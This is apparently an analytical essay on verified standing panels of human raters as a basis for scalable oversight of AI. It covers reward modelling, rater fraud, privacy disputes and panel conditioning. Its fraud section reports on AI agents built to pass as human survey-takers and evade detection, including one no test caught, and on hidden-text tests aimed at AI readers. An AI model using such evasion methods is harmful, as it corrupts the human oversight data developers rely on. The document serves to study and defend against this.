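# Long-running verified rater panels as a basis for scalable oversight

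## Human feedback, scalable oversight and standing panels

A standing panel is a fixed group of people whom an organisation calls on repeatedly over months or years. Survey researchers have long used such panels to follow the same households or voters over time. In AI development, the members would be raters, people paid by a developer to compare or score an AI model's outputs. A panel is verified if someone has checked that each member is a real, distinct person, usually by using an identity document, a live face check and account history.

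Developers need raters because much of what they want from a model, such as the right tone in a letter of condolence, has no automatic test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as work that people do for the company through data platforms. The documentation for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* mentions human trainers among the sources of training data. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgments enter every stage of alignment training (making a model behave as people want), and that researchers have examined the cognitive and social side of those judgments remarkably little.

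### From comparisons to a reward model

In the usual task, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, Lambert explains that this format is used because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that assigns any answer a single number, r, estimating how much people would like it.

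The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a positive strength and sets the chance that a judge picks answer a at a's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, does, and dividing through gives

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the reward model scores answer a at 2 and answer b at 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose a in 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices raters actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, which is 0.31 if the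 rater picked a and 1.31 if the rater picked b.

Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It assumes that all raters share one scale of quality and differ only by chance, so the kind of error in the ratings matters. If one rater in five chose at random between the pair above, the share of votes for a would fall from 73% to 68%, and the fitted gap between the scores would shrink from 1 to 0.78. If that same fifth always picked b because it is longer, the share would fall to 58% and the gap to 0.34. Random choices bring the scores closer together, which more data will compensate for, but a shared preference for length raises the score of every long answer, however many ratings the developer buys.

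The reward model then takes the raters' place. In reinforcement learning, it scores the AI system's answers, and training shifts the system towards answers that score well. The system can therefore learn to exploit any mistake in the reward model, a problem known as over-optimization. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured this by training a small language model to write short stories for a grader of similar strength, while a much stronger AI stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. To correct this, they stopped training, collected new expert feedback on the latest stories and updated the grader. In a second setting, where a model wrote plans for research experiments, repeated updates achieved the full benefit of training directly on the expert's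 scores with about a tenth of the expert judgments. No human expert took part, so the study provides evidence about how often a developer needs new judgments, but almost none about how well people supply them. Lambert similarly reports that, in practice, preference data works best when it concerns outputs of the model currently in training. Developers therefore need repeated rounds of ratings, and must decide each time whether to use the same raters.

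To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors first wrote model answers for the system to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, an efficient method because one ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then used reinforcement learning to train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences used in training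 came from "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

### Scalable oversight

All this assumes that a rater can tell which answer is better. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) said that for most tasks developers could still pay people for the answers, but that this would eventually stop working. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check unaided. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a judge who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. Volume can also make supervision difficult. Ye and Benton distinguish outputs that are too difficult for any human to supervise from outputs that a few experts could judge well if there were fewer of them.

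Most proposals for scalable oversight use AI to help with the checking. A critic model points out flaws, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, or a grader model marks an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Leike hopes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, so that each assistant is easier to check than the system it helps to check. Rubrics have spread fastest recently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes them as a practical alternative to conventional reward models from 2025 onwards. Lambert notes that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

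When AI does most of the checking, people are still needed, partly because an AI grader has to be tested against something other than another AI grader. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) treats one language model's verdict on another as circular. It proposes that people assess a set of examples without seeing the AI's scores, and that their assessments then replace, calibrate or test the AI judge. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a sampling plan in which the AI rates everything, people rate a subsample, and more of the human ratings go to the kinds of item on which the AI's ratings predict human ones badly. Each human judgment then represents many that nobody collected, so a careless one causes more error.

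People also make different mistakes from machines. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including deceptive model answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always picking the correct answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

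No such referee exists yet. The best selection rule that Shi and colleagues tried averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. An earlier study in the same line, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found less to gain. People corrected the AI on only 8.9% of items, and combining the two added 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a more encouraging result on a narrower task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), they combined human and AI fact-checks according to the AI's confidence and did better than with either alone. Human raters evidently know things that the models miss, but methods for using that knowledge are still poor.

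The case for using people is different in kind on questions of value. In a forum post that accompanied the DeepMind paper, also titled *Human-AI Complementarity*, the researchers argue that human values keep changing and that people are by definition more accurate about them. At least one reader disputed this. The argument does seem to need qualifying, since people are authorities on their own values but much less so on those of strangers, and forty contractors are strangers to most of a model's users.

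The human judgments that an oversight system relies on can be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that human approval does not indicate correctness on hard-to-supervise tasks without clear-cut answers. Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise to verify. Choosing raters better might ease the first three, but keeping the same raters for years does not by itself give them the expertise to check, for example, a proof they cannot follow.

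### Kinds of rater pool

Developers can find raters in several ways, which differ mainly in who gets in and whether the same people come back.

| Pool | How people get in | Do the same people return? |
|---|---|---|
| Open crowd | Anyone who signs up on a platform can take a task | Only if they happen to |
| Vendor's contractor pool | A data company recruits and screens workers for its clients | For the length of a contract |
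| Probability survey panel | Researchers draw people at random from a population and invite them | Yes, on a schedule |
| Verified standing panel of raters | An organiser recruits people and checks their identity | Yes, for months or years |

A probability survey panel is a standing panel whose members are chosen at random. Because everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, researchers can estimate how far the panel's answers are likely to be from the population's. With volunteers, those chances are unknown, so researchers have no such basis for an estimate, even if they have carefully verified each person's identity.

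Large developers mostly use contractor pools, and the boundary between a pool and a panel is blurred. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks spent on calibration and a larger share of the early batches discarded. One practical argument for a standing panel is that a team that stayed together might not have to repeat that calibration for every contract. Some research teams have come close to having such a panel. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, relied on a group that the vendor Surge AI recruited and managed, and thanked ten participants by name for their work and detailed notes. The recruitment company Respondent, by contrast, advertises "one panel for every data need", with more than 4.3 million verified people. That is a marketing claim about a pool of potential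 recruits, and identity checks alone do not make such a pool a standing panel.

The verified standing panel of raters is a design proposal with no founding text or school of research behind it. It combines survey researchers' methods for maintaining and replenishing a panel with data vendors' methods for screening raters and scoring their work. Much of the evidence therefore comes by analogy from one of these two practices. Some developers may already run similar panels, but outsiders would have trouble finding out. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT but gave no further information for GPT-4 and later work.

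### Four meanings of quality

Whether a panel gives better feedback than a crowd depends on which of at least four meanings of "better" is used. Authenticity means that the judgment comes from the real, distinct person who is supposed to give it, not from a borrowed account or a chatbot. Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct, and it can be measured only when someone knows the right answer. Self-consistency is how often a rater gives the same judgment when shown the same item again. Representation is how closely the raters' judgments match those of the people the system will affect.

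Researchers often use agreement between raters as a proxy for quality because it is easy to compute, but it does not track any of the four reliably. Raters can agree because they are all correct, but also because they all prefer long answers. The screened raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, whom Ouyang and colleagues had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time.

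A change can improve feedback by one measure and make it worse by another. Suppose every rater in the study by Shi and colleagues had secretly pasted in Sonnet's answers. Measured accuracy would have risen from 62.5% to 65.3%, but none of the ratings would have been authentic, and all the corrections that made the human ratings worth buying would have been lost. Or suppose that in a hypothetical panel of 100 raters, 80 score 85% on factual test questions and the other 20, who are working in their second language, score 70%. Dismissing the 20 raises the panel's average from 82% to 85%, but it also removes everyone who could have said how the system's answers read to a second-language speaker.

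Representation is the hardest of the four to check from inside a panel. Ouyang and colleagues made a partial attempt by splitting their raters into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time, and testing how well each model predicted the remaining group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were used in training. The small drop is good evidence that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of particular raters. But all five groups came from a single hiring process, and according to *Decoding Alignment*, 75% of the team were under 35 and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

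## Identity checks and account history as defences against fraud

The first purpose of verification is to ensure authenticity. How well it works depends on the kind of cheating, because a person who runs five accounts leaves different traces from one who pastes in a chatbot's answers.

### Kinds of fraud

An account may be a duplicate, or its original owner may have sold it. Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, found Facebook posts in which people traded worker identities for Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an open crowd. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, some researchers had blamed bots for bad data on the site. When Litman's team showed pictures of objects to respondents with a record of poor answers, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian English name, such as "brinjal"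 for eggplant. Video interviews then showed that respondents who looked like bots were people in other countries who wanted the money and often knew little English.

A rater can also give their true identity and still take their answers from a chatbot. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that such answers look human but carry systematic distortions from the model. These distortions, like a shared preference for long answers, do not average out across raters, so ten raters who paste from the same model give the developer roughly one opinion.

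*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that ran without identity checks. The researchers advertised it through social media and professional networks in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. After three weeks they had 32. In the fourth week the count jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them.

Finally, a real person working unaided can click at random or choose the worse answer on purpose. Identity checks can't catch either behaviour, because the person's identity is genuine.

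### What each check can catch

| Check | Duplicate or resold accounts | Pasted AI answers | Autonomous agents | Random or hostile answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Duplicates, but not later resale | No | Limits how many accounts they can use | No |
| Live face check | Resale, if repeated | No | Only at the moment of the check | No |
| Device data | Often | Sometimes | Often | No |
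| Behaviour over time | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Yes, with enough answers |

In a document check, the organiser asks for a passport or similar document, confirms that it is genuine and refuses to accept it twice. A fraudster therefore needs a different document for each account, which makes it hard to run hundreds of agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) examined enrolment on the platforms where they found the fewest suspicious responses, and concluded that the procedures there seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

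In a live face check, the member looks into a camera and software compares their face with the photograph on their identity document. This links the account to that person only at the time of the check. A check at sign-up cannot detect a later sale of the account, so organisers worried about resale have to repeat the check.

Device data covers the hardware, connection and software a member uses. Many accounts on one device suggest a single owner, though a family sharing a computer looks much the same. Signs of an automated browser suggest an agent, but device data cannot show where a person got an opinion.

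A standing panel helps most with checking raters' behaviour over time, because that check needs a long record. Suppose an organiser mixes in some comparisons for which it has trusted answers, and that honest raters match these answers 73% of the time while random clickers match them 50% of the time. After ten such comparisons, a rule that keeps everyone with at least seven matches would dismiss 27% of the honest raters and keep 17% of the clickers. After 100 comparisons, a rule that requires 62 matches would dismiss only about 1% of the honest raters and keep about 1% of the clickers. In an open crowd, where people come and go, an organiser can rarely collect 100 such answers from one person.

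A rater's record of matching trusted answers is little help against pasted AI answers, since the results of Shi and colleagues suggest that these may match at least as often as human answers do. A panel that rewarded its most accurate members could therefore end up rewarding the ones who cheat.

Each check has gaps, so organisers combine them. In *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific, a British company that supplies participants for online studies, lists identity verification, more than 110 screening checks and real-time bot detection. Mercer (2026) concluded in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents from polls anyone can join generally improves the data, but that no single method removes them reliably.

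### The dispute over AI survey-takers

How many agents get through is disputed. The dispute began with *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. Westwood built an agent that answered surveys as an invented person and kept its answers consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks (questions that test whether a respondent is reading), according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025).

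404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that the agent evaded detection 99.8% of the time, a broader claim than the abstract makes for that number. The article also reported that each fake response cost about five cents, while a person typically earns $1.50 for completing a survey. Between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to flip the predicted outcome of seven major national polls before the 2024 US election.

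Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that passing one survey is much easier than lasting in a managed panel. An agent in a panel would also need a credible account history, and it would have to get past device checks and searches for unusual patterns across many surveys. They distinguished people who use a chatbot for help, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate in a panel with no human involvement. In their view, Westwood had demonstrated only the second kind. They also complained that nobody could reproduce the result because Westwood had withheld the agent's code.

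Two of the five authors had ties to Prolific, one of the platforms the reply defends. Andrew Gordon works there, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the authors then released it themselves.

The distinction Rothschild and colleagues draw is sound, whoever pays them, and Litman makes the same point by comparing a piggy bank with a bank vault. It matters a good deal for rater panels, whose members must keep up an identity for months. But it shows only that Westwood's experiment did not test that harder case. Rothschild and colleagues themselves call for studies of whether agents can keep up an identity over time under a platform's scrutiny. Until someone runs such a study on a rater panel, the claim that long-term membership keeps agents out is plausible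 but unproven.

Prolific has tested the easier task of telling agents from people within one survey. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes running five agents 25 times each through a survey that contained several detection methods. One agent was a custom program that Prolific's engineers designed to avoid detection. The company's new check, which looks for signs of automated software, caught all 125 AI-completed surveys. It misflagged none of the 124 that people completed, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*.

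Other methods in the test did less well. Mouse tracking caught 94% of the agents and passed 96% of the people. A set of visual illusions caught every agent but also rejected 29% of the people. Ordinary attention checks caught only 32% of the agents, which supports Westwood's view that these questions no longer work as a way to tell whether a respondent is human.

The check raised no false alarms among 124 people, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4% (as a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number tested). The perfect score on agents is weaker evidence than the total of 125 runs suggests, because 25 runs of the same agent are not independent tests. Gordon also chose Prolific participants with the highest approval ratings, who were easy cases, so the test provides little evidence about how the check would treat newcomers.

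Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to collaborate on Gordon's research. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said that outsiders could not verify the findings because the company had not given them access to its tool. This is a fair objection to the perfect score, and Prolific's guarantee does not resolve it. The company refunds double the cost of a submission that its own check flags as non-human, so it refunds nothing when the check misses an agent.

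Westwood makes a milder claim about how common agents are than his paper's title suggests. He told the Association for Psychological Science that the most common form of fraud is probably still people rushing through surveys for money. He worries that groups selling accounts could build better tools than a lone professor.

Two field studies from 2026 have since tried to count the agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study that Gordon led and Prolific funded, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. The suspicious responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of modern AI. According to Retraction Watch, two of the seven authors worked for Prolific, a third had advised it, and the other four were academics who said the company had not paid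 them.

Zhang and colleagues, all at universities, found higher rates. They gave 12 tests to 211 people in person so they could discard tests that real people often fail. Five useful tests remained, including typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only an AI would read. Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, but only 2.4% of the in-person group did. On the online platforms, the share failing at least one ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on MTurk, with the other five platforms between 8.6% and 19.6%.

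The false alarms make little difference to the ranking. If 2.4% of honest people fail and every agent fails, agents made up just under 4% of respondents on Prolific and about 40% on MTurk. These estimates are probably too high, because people who paste text or look up answers can fail the same tests. That may also be why Gordon's study, which looked mainly for automated software, found fewer agents. Prolific's 6.0% failure rate did not differ significantly from the in-person result, which is independent evidence that broadly supports the company's claim that few agents get in. The 10.8% rate on CloudResearch's Connect panel did differ significantly. That seems at odds with Litman's statement that CloudResearch can identify AI agents with nearly 100% accuracy, although some of those who failed may have been people breaking the rules.

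Both studies suggest that the choice of platform matters more than any general rate of AI fraud. MTurk, which performed worst in both, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. *Public opinion trends in American society* adds that the threat seems much smaller when researchers identify and invite people beforehand than when anyone can opt in. The organiser of a standing panel could also recruit by invitation, since the panel needs few enough members to make finding them practical.

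Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew all their tests and could practise on the survey to build an agent, and the tests never caught it. The agent took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so using it would have lost money. A rater panel might be a more attractive target, because its members see the organiser's methods for months and skilled rating can pay far more than $1. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests and inventing new ones, and this matters more for a panel whose members have time to learn them.

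### Verified people who use AI

Even if a panel kept out every AI agent, its human members could still use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who work on OpenAI's models, some of them through the data company Mercor. Two said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One described seeing it "all the time" and said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that referred to problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor explained, "I just needed a little boost". Companies had hired these contractors for their judgment, and Mercor's contracts strictly prohibited the use of language models.

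Such testimony shows that the problem exists, but not how large it is. The best measurement so far is in Guntuku's *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (2026). Guntuku asked workers on a research platform to donate their ChatGPT histories and matched these to 712,930 submissions. Of the workers whose histories Guntuku's data covered, 68% had used AI on at least one study, but AI assistance appeared in only 1% of submissions. The rate had not detectably risen in more than three years.

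The sample could overstate or understate cheating. Participants used ChatGPT every week, so they might cheat more than others, but they were also willing to hand over their chats, so they might cheat less. The histories would not have shown any use of other chatbots.

Tasks that require writing produce much higher figures. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to one third in text-rich crowd work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises its participants as "100% human, ID-checked", in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting does not prove that someone used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for nearly half the sample to do it. None of these figures is specific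 to rating AI outputs. A rater who writes long critiques probably has more reason to use a chatbot than one who only picks between two answers.

Guntuku found that 5% of workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. If everyone had submitted equally often, these workers would have used AI in about 13% of their submissions and everyone else in about 0.4%. A panel organiser who found and removed the heavy users would eliminate most AI-assisted submissions while losing few members.

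But the usual account history would not reveal who they were. Platforms typically record what share of a worker's submissions clients have approved, and Guntuku found that clients almost always paid for AI-assisted work, even when their instructions prohibited using AI. Overall approval rates for assisted and unassisted submissions were similar. Years of approvals therefore show only that clients were satisfied. This also slightly weakens Gordon's test, which used high approval ratings to select "genuinely human" respondents. Those ratings may be good evidence that a respondent is human, but they don't reliably show whether that person works alone.

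Software that looks for AI use can also miss bounded responses, such as choosing from a list. Half of the assisted submissions in Guntuku's data involved such responses, but the platform's AI detector covered only open-ended ones. Most preference data consists of bounded responses, and a rater who clicks on answer A leaves no prose in which a reviewer could recognise a chatbot's style.

Where detectors do apply, a standing panel has to allow for false flags. Gordon reports that Prolific's separate check for AI-written answers wrongly flags 0.6% of honest submissions. Suppose such a check caught every assisted submission, and that these made up 1% of the total, as in Guntuku's data. Among 10,000 submissions, it would flag 100 assisted ones and 59 honest ones, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong. If the errors were independent, an honest member with 100 submissions would have a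 45% chance of at least one false flag. An organiser that dismissed people after a single flag would gradually lose its honest members.

An internal document that Cox obtained tells OpenAI contractors who review other contractors' work not to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." It also forbids reviewers to tell anyone why they are under suspicion, since this would make AI use easier to hide. As a result, honest raters who come under suspicion cannot answer the charge, because nobody explains it to them.

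Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output, and doubted that it made much difference with hundreds of others rating too. The arithmetic partly supports this. For the earlier pair of answers, honest raters choose answer a 73% of the time. A random clicker chooses it half the time, and a saboteur who always reverses their honest opinion chooses it 27% of the time, so the saboteur lowers its share of the vote by exactly twice as much as the clicker. In a group of 400, one saboteur has almost no effect on the vote. In a group of 40, the size of the team that rated outputs for InstructGPT, one saboteur lowers the share from 73% to 72%.

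A single saboteur is a minor problem even for a small panel, but resentment shared among raters could be a larger one. A saboteur who always chose the worse answer would be easy to find, because they would agree with trusted answers much less often than chance, but one who did so only occasionally would look like a mediocre rater. Since much contract rating is insecure work, better working conditions might prevent more sabotage than better surveillance.

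### How much fraud a check removes

The benefit of a check depends on how much work the fraudsters who pass it do. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a panel, and 10% of them are fraudulent. The organiser's check catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest applicants. The panel then admits 100 of the 1,000 fraudsters and 8,820 of the 9,000 honest applicants, so fraudsters make up about 1.1% of its 8,920 members.

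If each honest member provides one label and each fraudster provides five, which is easy for someone who does not read the material, fraudsters provide 500 of 9,320 labels, or 5.4%. This is still a large improvement, since without checks fraudsters would have provided 36% of the labels. But an organiser who reported only the share of fraudulent members would understate the share of fraudulent labels by a factor of almost five.

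A cap on how much work each member may do would bring the share of bad labels back to 1.1% without reducing privacy, but it would also limit the most productive honest raters. An organiser could instead allow more work only to members with a good record on comparisons with trusted answers, although for the reasons above this would do little against those who paste answers from a capable model.

Repeating the check helps if it catches fraudsters who passed the first time. A second check with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first, would cut the fraudulent share of labels from 5.4% to about 0.6%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because whatever got a fraudster past the first check may well work again. Repeated checks also remove more honest members. If a monthly check wrongly removed 2% of them each time, a panel would lose 22% of its honest members in a year. Panels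 that repeat checks therefore need an appeals process, or a person to review each removal before it takes effect.

A standing panel can save money by spreading the cost of these defences over many tasks. Suppose a thorough check, with a document, a live face check and a short interview, costs $20 per person. This adds $2 to the cost of each rating if the person rates ten items and leaves, but only one cent if they stay and rate 2,000. In Gordon's study of ten platforms, panels that recruit their own members charged more per response than marketplaces that pass on respondents from elsewhere, but were the cheapest per response of adequate quality. Prolific is a panel of the first kind, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the study compared survey respondents rather than AI raters.

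Fraudsters can spread their costs too. They can justify spending more on a better agent, or on buying an account from its owner, if the account gives access to a year of paid work than if it pays a dollar. An organiser that offers longer and better-paid work therefore has to spend more on checks to get the same protection.

### The price in privacy

Stronger identity checks require panel members to give up more personal data. Westwood's paper, as 404 Media reported, proposed more identity validation as one response to AI agents but warned that it raises privacy concerns. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb raised such concerns about AI raters in five complaints against Scale AI, a US data company whose Outlier platform pays freelancers to write prompts and rank answers. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts the number of workers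 at more than 900,000 and lists Meta, OpenAI and Google among the customers. noyb filed two complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

Scale AI's workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. Noyb's complaints call these checks invasive and say that Scale repeated them without explanation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The complaints also allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file was detailed enough to reconstruct a whole work session as a video. Some workers also say that they asked for their personal data and received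 no answer.

Scale denied the allegations the next day, calling them "unfounded and inaccurate". EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the company said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. Scale said it uses these practices to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A spokesperson said that a separate tool, which workers choose to switch on, records time and screen activity on some projects. Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that regulators had not established any wrongdoing by 3 November, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision.

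Much of the disagreement is about consent. Scale says workers agree to the checks, while noyb says the company forces the checks on workers, who cannot earn money without them. A standing panel would face the same objection, perhaps more strongly, because members who have come to depend on the income would find it hard to refuse a new check.

The data at issue is also effective against fraud. Typing patterns were the most effective test that Zhang and colleagues found, and mouse tracking came second to Prolific's own check in Gordon's comparison. Repeated face checks are the obvious defence against the trade in accounts that Litman uncovered. An organiser could keep less of this data, for instance by storing a score of how human the typing looks and deleting the keystrokes, but giving up these signals entirely would make fraud easier.

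A panel of a few thousand would need such data from far fewer people than Outlier does, though it would monitor each of them for longer. It would also exclude people who lack a suitable document or object to a face scan, so their opinions would be missing from the data even if all the remaining raters were honest.

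## What repeated interviewing does to survey panelists

Taking part in earlier surveys can change what people think, do or report in later ones. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning, and identity checks cannot detect it. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld listed it among the big unsolved problems of quantitative research in 1940. Nobody appears to have measured it in people who rate AI outputs, so the evidence has to come from survey panels.

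### How earlier surveys change later answers

*Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* (Toepoel, Das and van Soest, 2009) reviews the idea that survey questions can prompt people to keep thinking about a topic after the interview, talk about it with friends or read about it. Sturgis, Allum and Brunton-Smith, whose work the paper discusses, found that people's attitudes became more stable over repeated interviews and that their interest in political issues rose. In a rater panel, the same effects would improve self-consistency but might make the panel less representative of the public, which has not had the same practice.

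People also learn facts from being interviewed, and sometimes act on them. Battaglia, Zell and Ching, in another study from the same review, found that a survey about childhood vaccination made parents more aware of the vaccination programme, and that more of their children then got vaccinated. The parents' later answers were true, but they no longer represented families who had not been interviewed.

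Halpern-Manners (2013), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, adds that being asked a question may make people face the fact that their peers would disapprove of what they do or think. Some then change their behaviour, and others change only their answer. People may also come to trust the researchers and become more willing to admit to things, and they make fewer mistakes on the form as they get used to it.

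Finally, people learn how to shorten the interview. Mathiowetz and Lair, whom Toepoel and colleagues also cite, found that respondents to a health survey reported fewer difficulties with daily activities in the second wave than in the first. Each difficulty reported in the first wave had led to a series of follow-up questions. The researchers suspected that respondents had learned to answer "no" to avoid these questions, and that their health had not improved.

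Trust and familiarity with the questionnaire generally improve the data, while taking shortcuts harms them. It is harder to say whether reflection and learning facts help or harm the data, because they change the panelists themselves. A panelist can answer accurately but have become unusual.

These effects can also cancel out. If membership leads some people to follow the news more and others to stop exaggerating how much they follow it, average reported news use may not change. A researcher who finds no difference between old and new members has therefore shown only that there is no net effect.

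### Separating conditioning from attrition and real change

A panel's answers can change between two waves because the world changed, because the members changed, or because of attrition, when the members who dropped out already differed in their answers from those who stayed. Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007), in *Can I Use a Panel?*, worked out how far a refreshment sample, a group first interviewed at the second wave, can separate these causes.

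One of their examples is Stichting Pensioenkijker, a Dutch foundation that promotes knowledge of pensions. In February 2004, 7.6% of respondents in the CentERpanel, a Dutch household panel, said they had heard of it. A year later, 16.5% of those still answering said they had, compared with 11.3% of the refreshment sample. Awareness of the foundation had therefore risen by about 3.7 percentage points, and the returning respondents' figure was 5.2 points too high.

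Das and colleagues split that excess into two parts:

panel − fresh = (panel − stayers if new) + (stayers if new − fresh)

"Stayers if new" means how the remaining members would have answered if they had never been asked before. The first bracket is the conditioning effect and the second is attrition bias. Researchers cannot observe "stayers if new", but they can bound it using the number of people who left.

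By then, 10.7% had left. Conditioning would explain the least if none of the leavers would have heard of the foundation, so that everyone who had heard of it was among the remaining 89.3%. The stayers' first-time figure would then be 11.3/0.893, or about 12.6%. They actually reported 16.5%, so conditioning must explain at least 3.9 points of the gap.

The method is less conclusive when more people leave. Panel members were 6.2 points more likely than newcomers to say they knew what campylobacter is (a bacterium that commonly causes diarrhoea). But 18.8% of the original sample had left by then, and in the same worst case only 1.1 points of the gap can be attributed to conditioning, which is too little to distinguish from zero. To go further, Das and colleagues had to make assumptions about those who had left, and under each assumption they tried, conditioning explained nearly all of the gap.

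The study applied the method to 14 questions. Three of the four knowledge questions showed conditioning, while none of the ten questions about behaviour, circumstances, attitudes or expectations did. But the standard errors for those ten ranged from about 1.5 to 4 points, so the study could easily have missed an effect of three or four points.

Many panels have no fresh sample. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a paper on an Austrian election panel, relates the number of waves each person had completed, up to 23, to signs of carelessness such as failed attention checks and identical answers down a grid. This approach cannot distinguish whether people became more careful over the waves or careful people were more likely to stay.

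### Pew's American Trends Panel

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recruits the members of its American Trends Panel at random and sends them about two surveys a month on varied topics. It pays them $5 to $20 per survey. By October 2020, members who had joined in 2014 had taken 58 surveys on average.

In *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021) looked for conditioning in the six measures that Pew's staff thought most likely to show it. These were how often people follow government affairs, follow the news and discuss politics, whether they identify with a major party, whether they are registered to vote, and whether they vote. None was a factual quiz question, although the Dutch results suggest that such questions are the most sensitive to conditioning.

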